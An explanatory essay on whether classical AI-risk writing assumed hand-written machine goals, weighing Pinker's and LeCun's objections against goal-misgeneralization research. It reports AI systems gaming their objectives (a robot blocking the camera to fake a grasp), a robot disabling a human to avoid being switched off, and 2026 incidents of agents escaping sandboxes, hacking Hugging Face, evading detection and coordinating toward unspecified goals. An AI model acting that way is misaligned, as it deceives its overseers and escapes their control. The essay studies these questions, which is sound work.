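# Did classical AI-risk writing assume hand-programmed goals?

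## What it means to say that a machine's goal is programmed

Classical AI-risk writing is the work, published between about 2000 and 2019, on how advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe. It came before large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots, became the main form of AI. Its four dominant authors are Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014); the computer scientists Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* credits all four with the field's founding ideas. Classical AI-risk writing also includes papers on the same worry by machine-learning researchers in the later 2010s.

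Critics say classical AI-risk writing is wrong about how machines get goals. In their view, it assumes that an engineer types in one badly chosen objective, which a very capable machine then carries out to the letter. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this criticism in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of it in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Defenders answer that the classical authors expected goals to come from training, evolution, copied brains or accident, and that they used the mathematics of utility only to describe behaviour. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "programmed" can mean several things.

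### Four ways to give a cleaning robot a goal

Take a robot that cleans an office. The simplest way to give it a goal is to write one. Suppose its program contains a planner and a rule that scores every outcome by the amount of dirt removed. That rule is a utility function: it gives each outcome a number, and the robot picks the action with the highest expected number,

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

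where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the robot takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the score of that outcome. If a hurried sweep removes 10 units of dirt nine times in ten and otherwise removes nothing, its expected utility is 9. A careful sweep that always removes 8 units has an expected utility of 8. So the robot hurries.

When a goal is programmed, a person chooses the whole content of the rule, and the usual fault is that the rule leaves something out. In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that a clever agent scored on dirt collected would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has just collected back on the floor and starts again. The textbook suggests instead awarding a point for each clean square at each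 moment, perhaps with a penalty for noise and electricity. That rule is better, but it still doesn't penalize the robot for breaking a vase in its path, a kind of omission that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with an office-cleaning robot. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but won't think of every socket the robot might short out or every wall it might scratch.

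Modern systems mostly get their behaviour from training. People write a training objective, which is a score (a loss or a reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. The system's learned goal is whatever it comes to pursue through this process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, and added that it may not optimize for anything. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it isn't trying to do anything. A trained robot might likewise have habits but nothing worth calling a goal.

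Training can fail because the score is wrong, or because the robot learns the wrong goal even though the score is correct. As an example of the first, Amodei and colleagues imagined rewarding a cleaning robot when its surroundings are free of messes, and noted that it might disable its own vision so as not to find any. The second could happen if the dirt was dark and the floors were pale in every training office. "Remove dirt" and "remove dark patches" would then earn identical scores, and nothing in training would favour the goal the engineers intended. In an office with a black rug and spilled flour, the robot may scrub the rug and ignore the flour.

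Experiments have since produced this second fault on purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which reaching a coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The researchers had to infer these goals from behaviour. "Run right" fits what the coin agent did, but so does "run to the tall wall", and it took further tests to favour the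 first. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition beyond reinforcement learning (training by reward) and required that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes plain incompetence. This work shows that scoring a system correctly doesn't guarantee that it learns the intended goal, but it came after the classical period, so it can't show what the classical writers had in mind.

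A robot can also work out its goal from people. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. Their first step was to characterize the *set* of reward functions that fit, and the plural matters. If the human cleaner never enters the boardroom before ten, the robot can't tell from that alone whether cleaning disturbs meetings, whether the room is locked, or whether the cleaner just dislikes the place. (The Russell of this paper is the Russell of the classical four, who was therefore working on goals that nobody writes down at the very start of the period.)

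Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons instead. They gave cleaning a table as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write. In their method a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns an estimated reward $\hat r$ that predicts these choices, on the assumption that

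$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the estimated rewards summed over each clip. If the first clip is ahead by one unit, the predicted chance that the person picks it is about 73%. Meanwhile the system trains to earn as much estimated reward as it can. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward.

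No one types in the goal here, but people still choose who judges, what the judges can see, and what formula connects their clicks to their wishes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a failure caused by the limits of what the judges could see. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A cleaning robot could similarly stand in front of the mess. The black-rug problem can also come back, because the method still ends in ordinary training, though on an inferred score.

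A machine can also inherit its goals. Suppose somebody scans the brain of an experienced cleaner and runs a copy of it in a cleaning robot. This is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The copy would know how to clean, but it would also care about whatever else the cleaner cared about, such as wages, family and finishing early, and it might care about these more than clean floors. People choose whose brain to copy and whether to edit the copy, but they don't write the goals it inherits.

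A machine can also inherit its goal through evolution. Engineers might start with a thousand random control programs, keep the hundred that leave the cleanest offices, copy those with small changes, and repeat. The engineers choose the test for survival and the environment in which it takes place. A program that hogs the charging point could win because a charged robot cleans more, and it would keep hogging after the contest was over. In the standard example from biology, natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people care about food and love and often decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues used this example but warned that it is an analogy and would not hold up under close scrutiny. An evolutionary search with a test that people chose is hard to tell apart from training. The difference is clearer when programs copy themselves and compete without a designer's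 test, because nobody has written a score for them.

### Single, fixed and hand-written

The phrase "utility function" can come up in a discussion of any of these robots, and it causes much of the confusion because it has two uses. In the robot with the written rule, the utility function is part of the machine, and an engineer could point to the line of code. But the phrase can also describe behaviour from outside. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that runs on three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; if in the left square, move right; if in the right square, move left. Under suitable conditions this program is perfectly rational, yet the textbook remarks that it has no idea what its utility function is. The descriptive use is backed by a theorem that any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts *as if* it were maximizing some utility function. So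 an author who writes about "the AI's utility function" is not necessarily claiming that anybody wrote one.

The complaint about "one fixed, badly chosen objective" also combines three properties that can each occur without the others. A robot whose code lists clean floors, low noise and intact vases has a hand-written goal that isn't single. If the office manager can edit the list, the goal isn't fixed either. The robot that chases dark patches has a single goal that nobody wrote, and if the engineers freeze the network after training, that goal is also fixed.

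"Single" is the most ambiguous of the three, since a utility function returns one number however many concerns go into it. The textbook recommends utility functions for trading off conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, an online essay, defines a monomaniacal agent as one whose values never change with context, however many things it values. That definition is about whether values are fixed, which doesn't settle the matter. Even a fixed function can favour quiet during meetings and speed at night, because the time of day is part of the outcome it scores.

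Calling a goal "fixed" also requires specifying when it became fixed. *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, separates the claim that expected-utility maximization roughly describes powerful agents from the claim that an AI will have an explicit utility function from the moment someone turns it on. Only the second claim rules out a machine that keeps learning what people want while it works. It follows that showing a classical author assumed a fixed goal does not show that the author assumed a hand-written one.

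### Old-fashioned AI and two forerunners

Critics also say that the classical authors were thinking of GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", a name the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985 for systems that reason with symbols and rules that people wrote. The term describes how a machine's reasoning is built, which is a separate matter from where its goal comes from. A planner made entirely of hand-written rules could learn its goal by watching a cleaner at work, and a robot that sees with a trained neural network could have a hand-written utility function three lines long. Evidence that Yudkowsky expected symbolic AI in a given year is therefore evidence about the machine's reasoning, and a claim about its goals would need more evidence.

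Some of the first people to write about very intelligent machines expected them to learn rather than follow hand-written rules. *Intelligent Agents* recounts that in 1950 Alan Turing considered programming an intelligent machine by hand, estimated the labour, and decided it would be better to build a machine that learns and then teach it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and argued that it would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good believed it would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. An ordinary computer might work alongside it to handle the more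 formal operations.

The paper also cites the "principle of rationality", the recommendation to maximize expected utility, and Good adds that a reasoner must allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. So decades before the classical period, a writer could discuss expected utility and expect a neural network in the same paper. Good wrote little about the machine's goals, beyond the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper is evidence that not everyone pictured written rules, but it is weak evidence about goals and no evidence about what Bostrom or Yudkowsky thought forty years later.

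### Three claims in one accusation

The charge of assuming programmed goals can be a claim about history, about logic or about research, and different evidence bears on each.

The textual claim is that the classical authors said or expected that people would write an AI's goals by hand. The evidence is what they wrote and when, since some of them changed their minds. The strongest evidence is passages in which an author explains how a machine would get its goal. Vivid examples are weaker evidence, because a story about a machine told to make paperclips may be a forecast or only a way to isolate one step of an argument. It also matters whether a critic is describing how the authors thought AI systems would work or what goals they thought the systems would have. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, writes that the AI models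 in Yudkowsky's old posts were "hand-coded", which describes how the systems worked. When she summarizes the same worldview's position on goals, she writes that whatever values people try to program in, "they will be warped unrecognizably" as the AI improves itself. If she is right on both counts, Yudkowsky pictured hand-built machines that would not end up with the goals their builders wrote.

The dependence claim is that the risk arguments fail unless people write the goals by hand. Quotations can't settle this claim, because an author might expect trained goals and still make an argument that works only for written ones, or the reverse. One can test the claim by replacing the written goal in an argument with a learned, inferred or inherited one and looking for a premise that no longer holds. Some premises plainly wouldn't hold. For example, "The engineer forgot to list the vase" makes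 no sense for a copied brain. Experiments like the coin game are relevant whatever their date, because they provide evidence on whether a machine can competently pursue the wrong goal when nobody wrote that goal down.

The research claim is that the work's problems and methods suited machines with explicit goals, whatever researchers expected to be built. The evidence is what people worked on, what their proofs and models assumed, and how much of the work applies to a trained network whose goal nobody can read off. This claim could be true even if the other two are false, since researchers may study explicit utility functions simply because those are the ones they can analyze mathematically. There are exceptions, such as the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which MIRI supported and which is entirely about learned goals. But that paper comes from the last year of the period, so it is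 weak evidence of how the institute spent the earlier years.

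## The objection as Pinker and LeCun made it

Pinker and LeCun wrote for the public, against a fear they thought excessive, and neither was trying to write a history of the field. Pinker's two pieces on the subject don't name Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro, though he quotes Russell as an ally. So the two offer little evidence about what the classical texts assumed. They object mostly to the logic of the risk argument. They say a catastrophe would require designers who are both brilliant and very foolish, and they doubt that such people exist.

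### Pinker's genie

In a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker answers two fears. The first is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to dominate people. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that people want to beat rivals and accumulate resources because their brains are products of natural selection, which is competitive. A machine that was "designed rather than evolved" could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who barbecue themselves for people to eat.

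Many of the people he was criticizing would accept his premise that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power with it. It is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But by the same reasoning, intelligence doesn't bring kindness either. The shmoos show at most that a harmless superintelligence is possible, not that engineers would know how to build one.

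The contrast between designed and evolved machines also leaves out machines that get their goals from training. Pinker credits AI's progress in the years before 2018 to faster chips and to programs that learn from millions of examples. He doesn't discuss how such learning might affect a machine's goals, although one of his examples is relevant.

That example belongs to the other fear, that a machine could destroy people by accident. Pinker compares it to the stories of King Midas and the genie with three wishes. We "give an AI a goal" and then watch helplessly as it carries it out literally. An AI that has to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. An AI that has to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including us. An AI that has to maximize happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip or, if its makers trained it on pictures of smiling faces, fills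 the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so moronic" that they put it in charge of everything without testing it. He says they also require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand what people meant.

The smiling-face machine, an example Yudkowsky had used a decade earlier, doesn't fit this description well. Its makers showed it pictures, and it learned a category that matched them, so its goal is a learned goal in the sense used here. The error is in the goal it learned, not in how it read an instruction. The makers could still be called careless for not testing it on a photograph of a miserable person smiling, but to think of that test they would have had to suspect that the machine had learned the wrong thing. The makers of the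 dam machine only had to remember that there was a town. Pinker lists the two cases together and gives them the same answer, so by "giving" a machine a goal he can't have meant only writing one.

A year later Pinker repeated most of this argument nearly word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the collection *Possible Minds*. He dropped the shmoos and added an argument about institutions. Pinker points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and changed their rules and designs. He accuses the prophets of AI disaster of writing as if none of this had happened and engineers would suddenly hand the physical world to "untested machines".

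This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on how a machine gets its goals. If engineers release AI in small steps and fix what goes wrong, they can catch a badly trained goal as well as a badly written one. But this works only if the accidents are small enough to learn from and testers try the right conditions. The coin-seeking game agent would have passed any test in which the coin lay at the end of the level.

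The earliest warning that Pinker cites in the chapter is about a machine that learns, which fits poorly with the picture of a literal-minded genie. He traces the value-alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's goals match its makers', to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In a book of the early 1950s, Wiener compared the machine to a djinn, "which can learn and can make decisions on the basis of its learning", and warned that it need not decide as people would have.

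### Weighing goals and having them

Pinker argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence itself, as is working out what a speaker means from context, so neither is an extra that engineers might forget to install. If he is right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also know not to flood the town.

Suppose the dam's controller scores each outcome by subtracting one point for every centimetre between the final water level and its target. It can open the gates fully, which brings the water to the target but floods the town, or halfway, which leaves the water 10 centimetres too high but keeps the town dry. The first option scores 0 and the second scores −10, so the controller floods the town. If flooding the town also carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the first option scores −1,000 and the controller chooses the second. Its ability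 to predict and compare outcomes is the same in both cases. Without the penalty, it had no conflict between goals to resolve, because its only goal was the water level.

Pinker is therefore right that a capable planner can weigh conflicting goals, but the planner can only weigh the goals it has. He can't reply that a smart enough machine would come to care about the town, because he has already argued that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Understanding what people mean wouldn't make a machine care about it either, just as a con artist can be very good at reading other people's intentions without wanting to serve them.

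Pinker's claim holds for a controller whose goal is to do what its operators mean. If they ask it in plain English to keep the water level steady and it floods the town, it has misunderstood them. A more intelligent controller would make that mistake less often, so intelligence and safety would improve together, at least while the operators mean well. Nobody would have to list the town, the road or the fish. But somebody would still have to give the machine the goal of doing what people mean, and Pinker doesn't explain how. So the scenarios are not self-refuting, though he has a fair point that they look much less likely for a machine that already has this goal.

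### LeCun's five replies

LeCun is an AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. It starts from the same premise as Pinker, that intelligence supplies the means to reach goals but not the goals themselves. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, but AI did not go through natural selection, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They add that among animals, the urge to dominate seems to track testosterone more than intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy.

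The objection addresses a built-in drive for power, but not instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds raised this point, and Russell then gave the example of a robot that disables a human because the human might switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves LeCun's five-point reply.

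He began by saying that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. That is true of a task that ends, but it's less reassuring about what the robot does before it delivers the coffee, and it doesn't apply to Olds's example of an AI that has to make as much money as possible.

His second and third points are about the choice of objective. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms when it misbehaves in unforeseen ways. People already do this to each other through education and law.

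LeCun's remaining two points would apply whatever the machine wanted. He argued first that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a second machine designed only to neutralize the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones, but he offered no evidence that they always do. Bengio, trying to summarize the dispute, inferred from a remark of Russell's that the defending machine might also have the wrong values, and would be armed.

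LeCun then gave the objection in its best-known form, that instrumental convergence would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design super-intelligent machines and yet gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This is almost the same as Pinker's first premise. LeCun later compared the concern to worrying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

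Zador instead doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent would risk retaliation, and an omnipotent one could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

### An objective that its makers can edit

The participants argued over one real case, that of Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He meant this as an example of the right procedure, in which the company changes the objective when side effects appear. Russell thought it proved the opposite. He said Facebook's platform wasn't super-intelligent but was very powerful because it reached billions of people, "and yet they put the wrong objective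 function into it".

Both readings are fair, because each bears on a different part of LeCun's position. The episode counts against the idea that only idiots choose bad objectives, since Facebook employed plenty of clever people, but it supports the idea that people can notice a bad objective and replace it. Bengio worried that people might not always be able to do this. As agents grow more powerful, they get better at exploiting any gap between the objective and what people wanted, and each mistake does more harm, so there may not be "much time and warning" to react.

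LeCun said autonomous systems would need a "trainable part in their objective" so that their handlers could teach them to behave without reprogramming them, which he compared to raising children. He therefore didn't expect engineers to write the whole objective in code. He also listed points on which he and Russell might agree: people can't predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to update objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the minor aspects. He rejected the risk of accidentally building something powerful enough to threaten humanity whose objective was both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

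This makes it hard to read LeCun as a critic of hand-written goals. He assumed throughout that designers set the objective, by programming some of it and training the rest. He thought machines would be easier to control than people because their makers can change the objective directly, whereas society can only influence a person from outside. He objected to carelessly set goals and to goals that nobody can correct.

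Training part of the objective creates its own problems, one of which came up in the debate. LeCun suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real photographs, for example, from fakes made by a generator. Bengio answered that these discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps optimizing against it, the generator ends up producing the same kind of output over and over. A learned objective can therefore fail when a system optimizes against it, even if everyone involved was careful.

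LeCun also came close to distinguishing a training objective from a learned goal. He told Russell that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained them all in advance to optimize an objective, he said, and the systems then did their task "with no regards to the objective". He concluded that they had no way to depart spontaneously from their original behaviour. His description fits many trained systems, but his conclusion is only partly reassuring, because a system can go wrong without doing anything new. The coin-game agent, for instance, went wrong by behaving as it had in training.

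### From hard-wired drives to leaky sandboxes

LeCun's later work gives the designer a larger role. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes machines "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives, rather than by hard-wired programs" (quoted in Wollowski's 2024 summary of the same title). The objective itself, however, is hard-wired. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, an "intrinsic cost" module, which training can't alter, computes the machine's immediate discomfort. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. The machine acts to keep its discomfort low over the long run.

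Two details in the paper are hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2019 position. First, the paper requires that neither learning nor outside intervention can change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. This seems to conflict with his earlier demand that makers be able to add terms whenever something goes wrong, unless he meant only that nobody should alter the intrinsic cost while the machine is running. Second, the paper proposes giving robots equivalents of pain and hunger (low energy reserves), so an engineer would be installing part of a survival instinct even if machines did not get one from evolution.

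Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that an AI that dislikes running low on power, and realizes that people might not recharge it, has a reason to get control of the charger. LeCun's design also includes kinder drives, such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant, but nobody knows what code would produce them. Byrnes guessed at one method, in which people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or are praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the cost module. The network might then give high ratings to people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine for more, or to a film with strange textures that happen to fool it.

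Byrnes's example has the same problem as the smiling-face machine, but in an architecture with a hard-wired objective. He admits that he is filling in details LeCun left out, and that an AI with such a score wouldn't necessarily go looking for heroin. But his example shows that a fixed, hand-built cost module can still depend on a concept learned in training.

LeCun calls the general approach "objective-driven AI". In a LinkedIn post of August 2025, which TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes, he described machines that can act only towards "completing objectives we give them, subject to guardrails". One can write this as

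$$a^* = \arg\min_a \, C(\hat s(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\hat s(a)) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\hat s(a)$ is the result the machine predicts from action $a$, $C$ measures how far that result is from what people asked for, and $G_i$ is positive if the action would break guardrail $i$. The two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder lists humbler ones from the same post: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm near people, especially with a kitchen knife in your hand. The machine can't trade a guardrail away for faster service, which answers the complaint about single-minded goals. But each $G_i$ has to recognize a person, and "submission" and "empathy" are much harder to pin down than a person standing near a knife.

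LeCun doesn't think present language models have this kind of safety. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called them "not controllable" and argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a chance $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 1% and $n$ at 100, that is about 37%. The argument assumes that a model never recovers from an error, so it has little bearing on systems that check and revise their work. In a 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the further training of a language model. If developers can't reliably control a trained language model, they can't just add a safeguard term to it as they might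 to the coffee robot in his 2019 argument, so his confidence is about a kind of machine he hopes people will build.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, returns to the question of where a machine's objective comes from. LeCun describes a machine with a model of the world: people specify a target state and the machine searches for actions that lead to it. James Manyika, a Google executive, objects that scientists often don't know what they are looking for when they explore. LeCun answers that a machine could be curious if it could estimate how reliable its predictions were, because it could then try the actions whose results it could predict least reliably, much as eight-month-olds throw toys from a highchair to see if they fall. So he would build even open-ended exploration around something the designer specifies. He also says that "we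 will still be their boss" if AI systems become better researchers than people.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun on this and similar incidents: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun called the sandboxes that should have contained them "leaky and horribly designed" and considered the incidents entirely preventable. Bengio had described the recent incidents differently in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published three weeks before Forlini's article. He wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

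The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to cheat on a task is still, in a sense, doing the task. But if nobody asked it to break out, it is also a capable machine pursuing a goal by means its makers didn't want and failed to block. In 2019 LeCun said such a failure belonged to a fantasy world whose designers were both brilliant and stupid. In 2026 he is blaming bad design at a leading AI company. He can fairly say that the damage was limited and that people can build better sandboxes, as he always predicted, but it's harder for him to keep saying that nobody would be so careless.

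Bengio and LeCun also propose different remedies, though neither wants a machine whose goals simply emerge in training. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident people could build AI without "hidden goals, hidden agendas". His organization, LawZero, is working on what he calls Scientist AI, as an alternative to increasingly autonomous agents. LeCun wants machines that plan and act, with objectives and guardrails that people deliberately build in.

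Pinker's and LeCun's texts both support the charge that risk writers' scenarios need people who can build an enormously powerful machine, but who give it a goal that leaves out most of what they care about, put it in charge without adequate tests or safeguards, and then can't correct it. The shared charge can't be that risk writers imagined hand-written goals, because Pinker's examples include a trained goal and LeCun's proposals include a hard-wired one.

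## The same objection among AI researchers, 2010 to 2026

Some people who had read the classical authors closely, and in a few cases worked with them, made versions of this objection years before Pinker and LeCun did. They argued with particular texts, and sometimes with the people who wrote them, so their objections are better evidence on whether the texts made the assumption. They disagreed about what the mistaken assumption was. Some objected to the idea that a person writes the goal down, and others to the idea that the machine has one overriding goal.

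### Goertzel and the missing formula

Ben Goertzel designs systems that he hopes will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence of the kind people have. In 2008 the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) helped fund his open-source project OpenCog, and for a while he held the title of the institute's Director of Research. When he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by the institute told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone. He answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010).

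The "scary idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so a roughly human-like value system may not be good enough.
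- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest.

None of these premises mentions a programmer who types in a goal. The randomly picked mind is closer to the opposite, since nobody chose its goals. Goertzel was summarizing what he had heard and read, not quoting, so his summary is only modest evidence against the textual claim. Still, he knew the institute well and had good reason to mention hand-written goals if he thought the argument relied on them.

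Goertzel did think the institute's remedy required a written goal. A proof of safety would have to show that a certain kind of system is guaranteed to achieve some goal G, and somebody would first have to state G mathematically. Goertzel thought "safety" and "friendliness" were too nebulous for that. He argued that people grasp human values mostly through practice, empathy and memories of particular events, so the best way to pass them on is probably to interact with the AGI in real life. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, and to develop a theory of machine ethics from watching them.

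This is an early form of the research claim. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to provably friendly than anything the institute had made public, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any system feasible to build with high general intelligence would be partly unpredictable. His plan depended on the early systems staying weak enough to study, and he acknowledged that people who expected a hard takeoff would reject it for that reason. So he and the institute disagreed about both how fast AI would improve and how it would get its goals.

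### Karnofsky and Google Maps

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell wasn't recommending the institute to donors. One of his several objections was that the institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A LessWrong user reposted that objection separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

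Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like that route can change the settings. One could fit a utility function to its behaviour, he noted, as one could to any behaviour, but it has no quantity to maximize that would give it a reason to trick anybody. He then described tools and agents as two short programs with the same first step. Given a data set $D$, each program finds the action that scores best on some parameter $P$:

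$$A^* = \arg\max_A \, P(A \mid D).$$

An agent then carries out $A^*$. A tool shows $A^*$ to a person, together with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

Karnofsky objected that the institute's work took for granted a machine that acts on its own to maximize something. He wrote that the idea of a central utility function "seems to be simply assumed". He wasn't objecting to hand-written goals, since someone has to choose $P$ in both programs. One of his examples was Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which supports his claim well because it defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

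He also argued that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human mind as a black box and then enhancing it, might not allow a tool mode. But those routes wouldn't let engineers design a utility function either, so the institute's theory of friendly goals would be no use there. He asked which routes would let engineers design a utility function openly but not let them replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report. If there are none, the theory helps only where people could have built a tool.

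Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, thought the tool objection was wrong but conceded in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute hadn't written a clear answer to it. Another commenter argued that, although "tool" sounds reassuring, the mathematics of a safe tool isn't much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. Yudkowsky's long *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* later renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

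A system administrator in the same comments said he routinely writes programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, gives them the power to act with as little human input as possible. Language models later developed the same way. At first they mostly produced text for a person to read, which made them close to Karnofsky's tools and showed he was right that useful AI could start out that way. Companies then gave them the means to act, which led to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

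### Loosemore's many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI and cognitive psychology, came closest to the objection critics usually make today. In his 2012 essay *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, he attacked the story of a machine that sets out to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine too confused to tell the difference between these would misunderstand much else, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

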